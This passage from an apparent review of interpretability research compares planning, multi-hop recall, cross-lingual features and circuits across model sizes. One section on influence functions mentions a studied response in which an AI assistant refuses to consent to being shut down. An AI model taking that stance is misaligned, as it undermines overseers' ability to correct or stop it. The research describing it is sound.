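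These features affected the wording of the line as well as its ending. They helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". These results are evidence of both forward and backward planning, although Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

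The Qwen3 models mostly rhyme differently. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme for about 60 per cent. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of the second line become active after most of that line has been written. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which carries the rhyming sound forward, so a model can rhyme this way without having planned the second line around the rhyme.

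The researchers then tried to change the rhyme by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and amplifying those for another sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which shows forward planning. The words between the end of the first line and the rhyme also changed more than they would from random sampling alone.

However, the new wording suited the new rhyme no better overall than the original wording did. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines, then had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both. The larger models produced it slightly more often with the altered lines, a trend that suggests backward planning, but the effect is small.

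The comparison with Haiku is imperfect because Lindsey and colleagues injected features for particular words, while Hanna and Ameisen injected features for sounds. Many words share a sound, so fitting a sound requires less change to the line's wording. Qwen3 also has some features for particular rhyming words, which seem to prepare short phrases such as "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified features of this type in ordinary stories, larger models more often adapted the words before the target word. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, at most 10 per cent of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding wording.

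### Do other open models plan their rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a different conclusion about size. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and found signs of planning in all of them. Their method needs no transcoders. To turn a rhyme on "sick" into one on "pain", they calculated

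s = 1.5 × (average activation for lines ending in "-ain" − average activation for lines ending in "-ick")

and added s at a single token. At the last word of the first line, this made nearly every model produce the new rhyme about as often as it normally produced the original one.

That alone is weak evidence of planning. The intervention usually worked best in the lower layers, where it may just change the model's representation of the first line's last word. A model that uses that word only when generating the rhyme would then produce the new rhyme without planning it.

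Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the wording. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the wording itself made the rhyme more likely. The effect was stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. This is better evidence of backward planning, but a model that kept writing until a likely next word happened to rhyme, and then ended the line, would also score above chance.

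Steering at the newline, where Haiku's plan appeared, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 is larger than both and showed no comparable effect. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect to later words in four couplets.

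*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) used openly available transcoders to test whether the Haiku result holds in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the newline strongly affected the next word but not the rhyme. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, and the line still had its usual kind of ending.

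These transcoders might lack the right features, so Jacopin also ran a test without them. It used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin replaced the newline activations in one poem with those from the other, at every layer, and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was sensitive enough to detect a switch rate of about 1.4 per cent.

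Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted. Later words can still attend directly to the end of the third line, so the test does not rule out a plan stored there. The result does fit the finding by Maar and colleagues that the newline matters in only a few models, all larger than those Jacopin tested. In Gemma 2, a plan at the newline may appear between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Google distilled both of those models, so the difference is not simply due to one being distilled and the other trained ordinarily.

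### Two-step questions: one part grows, the other does not

Some mechanisms combine steps that change differently as models get larger. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother, Lula. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) measured these two steps separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 questions of 52 types.

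For the first step, they took the activations x at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted them to word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. The recall score is

log softmax(LayerNorm(x) W_U),

read off for the first token of "Stevie Wonder", where W_U is the matrix that turns activations into scores for each token. They then checked how often this score was higher than in a prompt that did not describe Stevie Wonder. One comparison changed the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the other changed the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

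For the second step, they shifted the activations in the direction that most increased recall of Stevie Wonder. If the model uses that information, its answer should move closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each step succeeded at the best layer, where 0.50 is chance.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, compared with another song | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
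| First step, compared with another relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second step | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The first step improved with model size, while the second stayed about the same. The number of question types with strong evidence for the first step rose from 18 to 34 in tests that changed the song, while the number for the second step fell from 10 to 5. The success rate for both steps together rose only from 0.38 to 0.43 in tests that changed the relation, and showed no upward trend in tests that changed the song. Chance is 0.25 in both cases.

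Nearly all the improvement in the first step came between 13 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 also switches from multi-head to grouped-query attention between those sizes, so the improvement may not be due to size alone. Yang and colleagues tested one possible route, one layer at a time, and the models may combine the facts in ways this test would miss.

Later research is consistent with a weak second step but shows that how weak it is depends on the question. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families complete the first step in early layers. It suggests that the second step may be difficult because it starts too late in the network.

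*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) compares 41 models on questions chosen to prevent shortcuts, such as having often seen a song's title alongside the name of the singer's mother. Larger models did better in every family, but only slightly. Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 7.6 per cent. Both succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when the linking fact was a country, but only about 6 per cent when it was a year. An average across question types would hide these differences.

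When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas and then correctly answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer, so the two-step mechanism and a shortcut can coexist in the same model.

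### A new mechanism or a stronger one?

The results on "a" and "an" in Qwen3 show how a mechanism can strengthen gradually yet seem to appear suddenly. The model writes "an" only if its planning features raise the score of "an" above that of "a". Suppose "a" starts 2 points ahead, and the planning features add 1 point to "an" in a medium-sized model and 3 in a large one. Only the large model writes "an". If researchers multiply the medium-sized model's planning features by five, the features add 5 points and that model writes "an" too. Both models have the mechanism, but without this intervention it is strong enough to determine the output only in the large one. Scoring each answer as right or wrong can make such a change look more abrupt than it is.

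The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models behave much like the medium-sized model in this example. They activate many planning features on the sentences they get right and far fewer on those they get wrong, and amplifying the features helps. The 14-billion-parameter model activates many planning features even when it fails, so its remaining errors probably have another cause. The evidence therefore suggests that an existing mechanism becomes more reliable between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

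The case for a new mechanism is stronger when the 4-billion-parameter model is compared with smaller ones, because the smaller models have very few active planning features. The transcoders have 163,840 features per layer at every model size, so smaller dictionaries do not explain this. But a single dictionary can miss many features, and the 4-billion-parameter model's extra layers may matter as well as its size.

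Other results suggest that there is no sharp boundary even there. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B sometimes writes "an" where it should, while the instruction-tuned version never does. Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a different answer shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models. For example, steering a model from "eye" to "heart" made it write "an" less often, even though the article comes before the noun. This could be planning, but the steering vector may also carry a preference for one article. The steering test is also easier to pass, since the proportions only have to shift in the right direction.

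The size at which planning becomes reliable also depends on the task and the training. Qwen3 8B is perfect at choosing "is" but unreliable at choosing "an". Its base version is slightly better at "an". None of the base models up to 14 billion parameters recalls "is" well. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task rather than acquiring one general ability, and they suggest that common tasks come first. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task.

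Training may also explain why planning develops late. In pre-training, a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn simpler ways to reduce their errors first, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from text it has written itself, may put more pressure on it to plan. If so, two models of the same size could differ greatly in how much they plan, which a trend based on size alone would miss. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would help test this.

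### What absence in the largest model can tell us

Not finding a mechanism in the largest model of a series is weak evidence that a larger model lacks it. Qwen3 14B hardly adapts its lines to a planned rhyme, but the smallest Qwen3 models never chose "an" either. The 14B model also has features that prepare short phrases such as "in the night", which could be an early form of planning over longer distances. A much larger Qwen model might therefore be able to plan a whole line.

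It is risky to assume that a larger model uses the same mechanisms as a smaller one, or more developed versions of them. Gemma 2 9B seems to use the newline in planning rhymes while Qwen3 32B does not, so a larger model may solve the same problem in another way. The second step in factual questions showed no growth across a tenfold increase in model size, so features that could develop further don't always do so.

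A mechanism's absence is more informative if researchers test for its parts as well as the finished behaviour. If a model fails but succeeds when its relevant features are amplified, a larger model may well succeed unaided. If several dictionaries reveal no relevant features at any size, and steering has no effect, researchers have less reason to expect the mechanism in a model slightly larger than those in the series. The test must also be able to detect a weak effect. Jacopin's test could have detected a switch in rhyme in fewer than 2 per cent of lines, which makes its negative result for Gemma 2 2B credible, but that result is weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

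## Do concepts become less tied to one language?

A small model might use largely separate features for "small" and the French "petit", while a larger one uses a shared concept for both. Anthropic found signs of this shift in its own models. Results from open families are less clear, with some tests showing slightly more sharing in larger models and others showing no consistent trend. Sharing matters because a probe or steering method developed on English text is more likely to work in Korean if the model uses the same concepts in both languages.

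### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found similar circuits in each language, with three parts that they could change separately:

- The operation is to find an opposite. When they suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
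- The operand is the word "small". Replacing its features with those for "hot" made Haiku give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- The output language depends on features that detect the language of the prompt. Replacing these changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

The new features for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts, yet they also worked in French and Chinese. But the circuits were not identical across the three languages. Of 27 features in the shared parts, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuit for all three. The synonym features also had to be set to six times their normal strength.

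*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the task on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with six words in nine languages. It reports neurons for particular languages and particular concepts, but no single neuron that represented "opposite" in every prompt. Several neurons together could still represent the operation across languages.

### Measuring the overlap

To find out how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and their translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each text. For each layer they calculated

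overlap = (features active in both texts) / (features active in either text).

The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Each pair of texts goes through the same model and the same dictionary, so this measure doesn't require matching features between models of different widths.

The invented figures below show why the comparison with unrelated texts is necessary. Suppose that every text activates 100 features in a certain layer.

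| | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features shared by a text and its translation | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Features active in either | 170 | 140 | 140 |
| Overlap | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Features shared by unrelated texts | 20 | 20 | 56 |
| Overlap of unrelated texts | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Difference | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Both large models have the same overlap between translations. In model A, most of this overlap depends on the texts having the same meaning. In model B, nearly as many features are active in both texts whatever they are about, so the overlap due to shared meaning is smaller than in the small model, even though the total overlap is more than twice as large.

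Features for punctuation can cause this problem. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) measured the overlap between languages in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, using features that matter for grammatical agreement. Most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation or parentheses.

Overlap also does not show that the model uses a feature in both languages. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested for such use by intervening on one feature in Gemma 2 and one in Gemma 3 that help start a translation. Removing the feature lowered translation quality in every language setting tested in Gemma 2 and in all but one in Gemma 3, including translations that involved no English.

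### The evidence from Anthropic

The earliest evidence that larger models share more between languages came from training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated which training passages made a model more likely to give a particular response. Roughly, the influence of a passage is

g_rᵀ H⁻¹ g_p,

where g_r is the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the probability of the response, g_p is the same for the passage, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current parameters. Influence is high if learning the passage would push the parameters in a direction that also makes the response more likely.

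The researchers studied models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each model, they found the ten English passages with the most influence on two English responses. In one response, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, and the other was a simple factual completion. They then translated the prompts and responses into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English passages on the translated responses. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew gradually with model size.

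The series has four sizes, more than most, but only two responses. The growth in influence between languages may also be one effect of a more general shift from matching words to matching meanings. In the smallest model, the top 20 passages for the shutdown response all shared short strings of words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. Translation removes the shared words, so passages like this could hardly have kept their influence. In the largest model, the top passages shared few words with the response but had a similar theme, such as a ship's computer pleading with its crew to stay.

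The method is also limited to the MLP layers, and Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data. It measures whether two texts would change the parameters in similar ways, but two texts can do this without activating the same features.

Lindsey and colleagues provide more direct evidence by measuring how much features overlap between languages. They compared Haiku with a smaller Anthropic model and found that features near the beginning and end of the models were specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared more. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, and the difference was especially large between Chinese and either English or French. Anthropic describes the shared space as a kind of universal "language of thought", though it says Claude uses it only "sometimes".

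Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the share of multilingual features increases with scale, based on a difference between two models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two may differ in training data as well as size. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic has not released either model.

### What open families show

The widest comparison of sizes in open families concerns verb endings. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, asked whether models use the same attention heads to make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages. In Spanish, for example, "meter" (to put) becomes "meto" after "yo" (I) and "metes" after "tú" (you). The researchers ran a prompt ending in "yo" and replaced one head's output with its output from the same prompt with "tú". They scored each head by

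M = (Δ_patched − Δ_yo) / (Δ_tú − Δ_yo),

where Δ is the model's score for the ending "-es" minus its score for "-o". If Δ is −2 with "yo" and 4 with "tú", a head that raises it from −2 to 1 scores 0.5, which means that it restores half of the difference.

In six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the scores of all the heads had an average correlation of 0.59 between different languages with verb endings. Many of the same heads therefore matter in different languages.

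Gidi and colleagues then repeated the analysis on a smaller set of languages in five sizes of BLOOM (560 million to 7.1 billion parameters), three of Qwen2 (0.5 to 7 billion) and two of Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). The similarity between languages rose with size in some families but levelled off or changed little in others. Instruction tuning did not consistently raise or lower it.

This null result is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because the two studies measured different things. Verb endings are specific to particular languages, and sharing seems to depend on whether two languages need the same operation. For instance, English resembled the other languages more in the third person singular, where it adds an ending ("speaks"), than in forms without one. Larger models could therefore share more concepts across languages without sharing more of the mechanisms that handle verb endings.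 Gidi and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, which may remove part of the advantage of larger models.

Studies of features in Qwen models suggest that concepts become at most slightly less tied to one language as models get larger. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified the features most associated with toxic text in each language separately, then measured how many of them the languages shared. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and it was somewhat stronger and more stable in Qwen3 8B than in Qwen3 1.7B. In both models, it varied between pairs of languages.

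*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two Qwen models shared features between languages to a closely matching degree at each layer. In both, sharing kept rising with depth, whereas Anthropic and *Qwen-Scope* describe a peak in the middle layers. A Gemma model shared about 90 per cent of its features between languages. Model family therefore seems to matter a good deal, as it did for the largest activations.

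The first half of the hypothesis, that small models keep languages largely separate, is also doubtful. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features in Llama 3.2 1B that respond to between 9 and 15 languages, mostly in the early to middle layers. Those features may come from the larger Llama models that Meta used to make it. But *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 0.5B also represents different languages similarly, especially in its middle layer. If sharing begins at such small sizes, a series that starts at 1 billion parameters can show only whether sharing increases further.

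### A neutral concept or an English one?

Features that respond to both "small" and "petit" could represent a concept that isn't tied to any one language, or the model could translate "petit" into English, process it in English and translate the result back. These possibilities are hard to tell apart. Even the swaps in Haiku fit both, because features taken from an English prompt would also work in French if the model converted French into English first.

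In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for English in the intermediate layers of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models tasks such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. At each layer, they used the logit lens to convert activations into word probabilities, as Yang and colleagues did for two-step questions, and compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent, "flower".

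The 70-billion model went through three phases on the translation task:

1. In layers 1 to 40, neither word had a noticeable probability, and the predictions were spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary.
2. In layers 41 to 70, the English word was the more likely of the two.
3. In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

The smaller models followed the same pattern, with English rising around the middle layer and Chinese overtaking it near the end. A tenfold increase in size therefore did not remove the intermediate English stage. This may be unsurprising, since English made up 89.7 per cent of the training data for the whole family and Chinese only 0.13 per cent.

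Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers contain concepts that are not words in any language but lie closer to English words than to others. They do not conclude that the models translate into English. The logit lens shows only the part of the activations that points towards words in the vocabulary. To estimate the size of that part, they measured how closely the activations aligned with the vectors for output words, on a scale where a typical word vector scores 100 per cent. Alignment was about 20 per cent until layer 70, then rose to about 30 per cent as the Chinese word became dominant. The lens therefore does not show most of what the middle layers represent.

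Later studies mostly support this middle position. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B and the multilingual model Aya. They found features for grammatical concepts that many unrelated languages share, and suggest that the common medium may be concepts rather than English words. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether such features become more common with size.

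In Haiku, the shared features for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. Those equivalents depend more on additional features for the output language. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes a similar default and traces it by layer. For output in Norwegian Nynorsk, the combined probability of common English function words rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to a peak of 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by layer 33. For Russian output, Cyrillic text stayed at 10 per cent or less until layer 23 and reached 97 per cent by layer 33. Experiments that replaced activations placed these changes at matching layers, so the pattern is not just a product of the logit lens.

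Models seem able to share concepts across languages without defaulting to English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and found that they formed shared representations even when no language was dominant. This suggests that the shared concepts and the lean towards English have different causes, and that a larger model could share more concepts across languages while still leaning towards English.

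A sharper test would use two meanings that share a word in English but have separate words in another language. English uses "bank" for both the side of a river and a business that lends money, while French uses "rive" and "banque". If a model translates "banque" into Chinese through the English word, features for rivers should become weakly active during the translation, which should not happen if it uses a concept not tied to any one language. Running this test at every size in a model family would show whether models rely less on English words as they grow.

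### What else could increase the overlap?

The larger model in a comparison may simply be better at the second language. If a model barely understands Chinese, a Chinese passage can't activate the right concepts, however the model organises them. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) shows how much competence changes within Gemma 3. It measured how much performance models lost on maths problems when moving between several languages.

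| Model | Accuracy in the target languages (%) | Loss between languages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.9 | 24.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.1 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.4 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 13.0 | 5.0 |

The accuracy lost between languages shrinks steadily as Gemma 3 grows, as the hypothesis predicts. But overall accuracy rises at the same time, and a model that solves almost every problem has little room for a gap between languages. The loss can also be small because a model fails in every language, as Gemma 4 E2B does. Qwen3 4B is more accurate than Gemma 3 4B yet loses more between languages, so neither size nor accuracy determines the loss. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) also found that larger models transfer knowledge between languages better, with diminishing gains. These results describe behaviour, and a model could achieve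 them by learning each language well separately.

Competence may explain test scores better than it explains how much of a model's internal machinery is shared across languages. Gidi and colleagues found that languages and models with similar accuracy could still differ noticeably in how much they shared attention heads.

Training data are another possible cause, since sharing between languages can increase during training while model size stays fixed. In BLOOM 1.7B, Gidi and colleagues found that the heads used for verb endings tended to become more similar between languages over 300,000 training steps. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracks BLOOM models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters through training and describes a shift from neurons that represent a concept in one language to neurons that represent it in several. If a larger model also trained for longer,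 the extra training alone could explain why it shares more.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that small models, each trained on a single language, became steadily more similar as their training data increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, as measured by CKA on translated sentences. Five larger models of about 1 billion parameters, each from a different group and for a different language, also matched better than chance. Separate models have no features in common, so their similar geometry can't show that a multilingual model routes two languages through one concept. Showing that requires evidence from shared features and interventions.

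More multilingual training does not guarantee more sharing between languages. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Gemma 2 9B with Aya Expanse 8B, a model designed for multilingual use. In Gemma 2's middle layers, average correlations between languages were consistently above 0.5. In Aya Expanse, they exceeded 0.5 only among languages with plenty of training data and among languages from the same region. The paper suggests that differences in architecture and training caused this.

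Shared word pieces can also raise the overlap. English and French share many word fragments, and features that respond to those fragments will be active in both languages even if the model has no concepts common to both. This probably does not explain the difference between Anthropic's two models, since the improvement was most notable for languages with different scripts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) separated script from language in Gemma 3 27B and found that language affected which features were active more than script did. The same sentence in Serbian and Russian, written in the same script, had an average overlap of only 0.50.

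A model may seem to pass through English partly because its vocabulary has no single token for the word it needs. When Wendler and colleagues asked Llama 2 to repeat a word in the same language, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word or faster, whereas in French, German and Russian the English word became probable first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian words.

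Finally, the dictionaries may differ in size. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Haiku. A larger dictionary might lower the overlap by splitting a shared feature for "small" into English and French versions, or raise it by including rare abstract concepts that a smaller one lacks.

The dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues made for Gemma 3 would allow a fuller test. Researchers could measure the overlap between translated passages in each model, subtract the overlap between unrelated passages, and use only passages that even the smallest model understands in both languages. The larger models were also trained for longer, which would remain a confound. Apertus, a Swiss multilingual family with 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, would extend the range of model sizes, but the tools for it are at an early stage. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes its autoencoders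 as the first for Apertus, and they cover only one layer of the smaller model.

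## What has been found inside models of 70 billion parameters and more?

Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters seem to use the same algorithm to track what characters in a story believe, which is the clearest result at this size. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind never released, researchers located the attention heads that choose the letter in a multiple-choice question but only partly explained them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has trained feature dictionaries for still larger open models, but nobody seems to have published circuits for them.

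Studying a large model directly can test whether a trend found in smaller models continues, and it reduces how far researchers must extrapolate to larger models. Hanna and Ameisen studied circuits in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, so applying their findings to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating about seventyfold. From a result at 405 billion parameters, the factor is about 2.5. But testing a trend requires taking the same measurement on smaller models in the same family. Marks and Tegmark did this for truth directions in models up to Llama 2 70B, but most studies of large models cover only one size.

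### How Chinchilla picks an answer letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) asked whether methods developed on models like GPT-2 small would still work on Chinchilla 70B, which is more than 500 times larger. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, while GPT-2 small has 144. Each prompt contained a question from the multiple-choice exam MMLU with four answers labelled A to D, and the model had to predict the letter of the right answer as the next token.

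This requires the model to work out which answer is right and then find its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step, which the smaller Chinchilla models could not do:

| Chinchilla model | Accuracy when scored by letter | Accuracy when scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge, since it did better than chance when scored by the text of the answers. Another test required no knowledge, because the models only had to pick which of four options matched a given fragment of text. Again only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones put their probability on the four letters but spread it evenly, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to choose the right one.

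As with the choice of "an" in Qwen3, results from the smaller models did not indicate what the largest could do. But the reason may be training data rather than size. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the data contained few multiple-choice questions, and results from later models support this explanation. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral, for example, does slightly better on MMLU than Chinchilla 70B.

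To find the heads responsible, the researchers used logit attribution. Because every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the direct contribution of a component with output f to the token scores is

Δ = W_U f / RMS,

where W_U again converts activations into token scores, and RMS is the typical magnitude of the final activations, by which the model rescales them. Subtracting the average contribution to A, B, C and D shows how far the component favours the right letter over the other three. One run of the model gives this figure for every component, which matters when there are thousands of them.

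On 128 prompts from six topics that Chinchilla handles well, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80 per cent of the total positive effect. Lieberum and colleagues then recorded the outputs of these 45 components on one question and inserted them while the model answered another. The model mostly switched to the letter that was right for the first question, so these components are largely enough to determine the answer.

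The heads fell roughly into four groups. Correct-letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right label and copy it to the output. Single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer, while uniform heads attend to all four about equally. Amplification heads, late in the network, seem to strengthen a choice that earlier components made. Most of the 13 MLPs also favour only one or two letters. The model's good score therefore comes partly from a general method and partly from components that work only for particular letters.

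The correct-letter heads appear to depend on earlier heads that the researchers call content gatherers. These attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the right answer and bring back information about it. The correct-letter heads use that information in their queries to find the matching label. Similarly, S-inhibition heads in the John-and-Mary circuit change the queries of the name-movers. Lieberum and colleagues did not verify every connection in the Chinchilla circuit and did not study how the model identifies the right answer.

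### Why the explanation stayed partial

To find out what information determines where the correct-letter heads attend, Lieberum and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the heads' queries and keys that would preserve their effect. When they kept only three dimensions, the heads contributed as much to the right letter as before. In these three dimensions, the keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each right answer pointed roughly towards the corner for that answer's label.

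This suggested that the heads represent "the second item in a list" or "the fourth item in a list". If so, they should work with any labels, which the researchers tested by changing the prompts:

- Changing the punctuation between the options, or removing the introductory sentence, made little difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
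- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The heads therefore seem to use both an item's position in the list and the identity of the letters A to D. For other labels, the queries and keys pointed in similar directions but were weaker. Lieberum and colleagues summarised a correct-letter head as a few lines of code with variables such as the item's number, but warned that these names are only approximately right. One could not predict from the code what the head would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

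Some results remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later components compensated. The paper calls its findings "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

The standard methods located the final steps of a mechanism in a 70-billion-parameter model and confirmed them by intervention, but did not trace the whole mechanism. It is unclear whether the model's size made the heads hard to understand. Earlier studies of small models mostly traced where information flows rather than determining exactly what it is, so they offer little basis for comparison. The smaller Chinchilla models don't offer one either, because they fail at the task and have no working circuit to examine.

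### How Llama tracks what characters believe

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, made more progress with a different task. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. A model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

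In Llama 3 70B, the researchers found that the model first marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then answers the question about Carla and the cup in two steps:

1. The token for each drink carries the marks of the character and container that go with it. The question supplies the marks for Carla and the cup, and the model uses them to find the matching drink. What it retrieves is that drink's own mark, "second".
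2. The model uses the mark "second" to find the second drink in the story and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a mark beside the information and sends another to a later token. When an attention head matches the two copies, it fetches the information. This lets the model store a story before the question appears.

Their most convincing experiment used a second story with the order reversed and new drinks, so that Carla came first and filled the cup with tea. They took the activations at the last token of the second story and inserted them at the same point in the original story. After layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the activations there contain the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The theory predicts this answer because the activations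 carried the mark "first", and the first drink in the original story was beer. Few other explanations would predict it.

A third lookback operates when a sentence in the story states that one character can see the other. The model connects that sentence with the question, which changes its answer about what the observing character knows. The researchers are less certain what information the model retrieves here. They suspect it is the mark of the character being watched, but could not settle this using stories with only two characters.

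Prakash and colleagues repeated their main interventions on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B and concluded that both use the same mechanism as the first model they studied. The three models come from two developers, and the largest is nearly thirty times the size of the smallest. This is stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than similar heads or representations would be, because they changed the activations and got the answers that the algorithm predicts.

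The comparison has limits. Each experiment used 80 examples, all questions the model had answered correctly. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers also isolated the small part of the activations that carries each mark, but they lacked the computing power to do this in the other two. They therefore traced the information through tokens and layers but did not establish in detail which heads move it. They chose models that perform well on the task and did not trace the mechanism in any smaller Llama, so the study does not show at what size the mechanism develops.

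The mechanism may also vary more between texts than the main results suggest. On BigToM, a set of stories about beliefs, Llama 3 70B seemed to use the same steps but stored the marks in different parts of its activations. A tool built to read the marks in one kind of story might therefore fail on another, even in the same model. When the researchers increased the number of characters, containers and drinks to three each, none of the models they tested consistently solved the version where characters can see each other.

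### Signals and features without circuits

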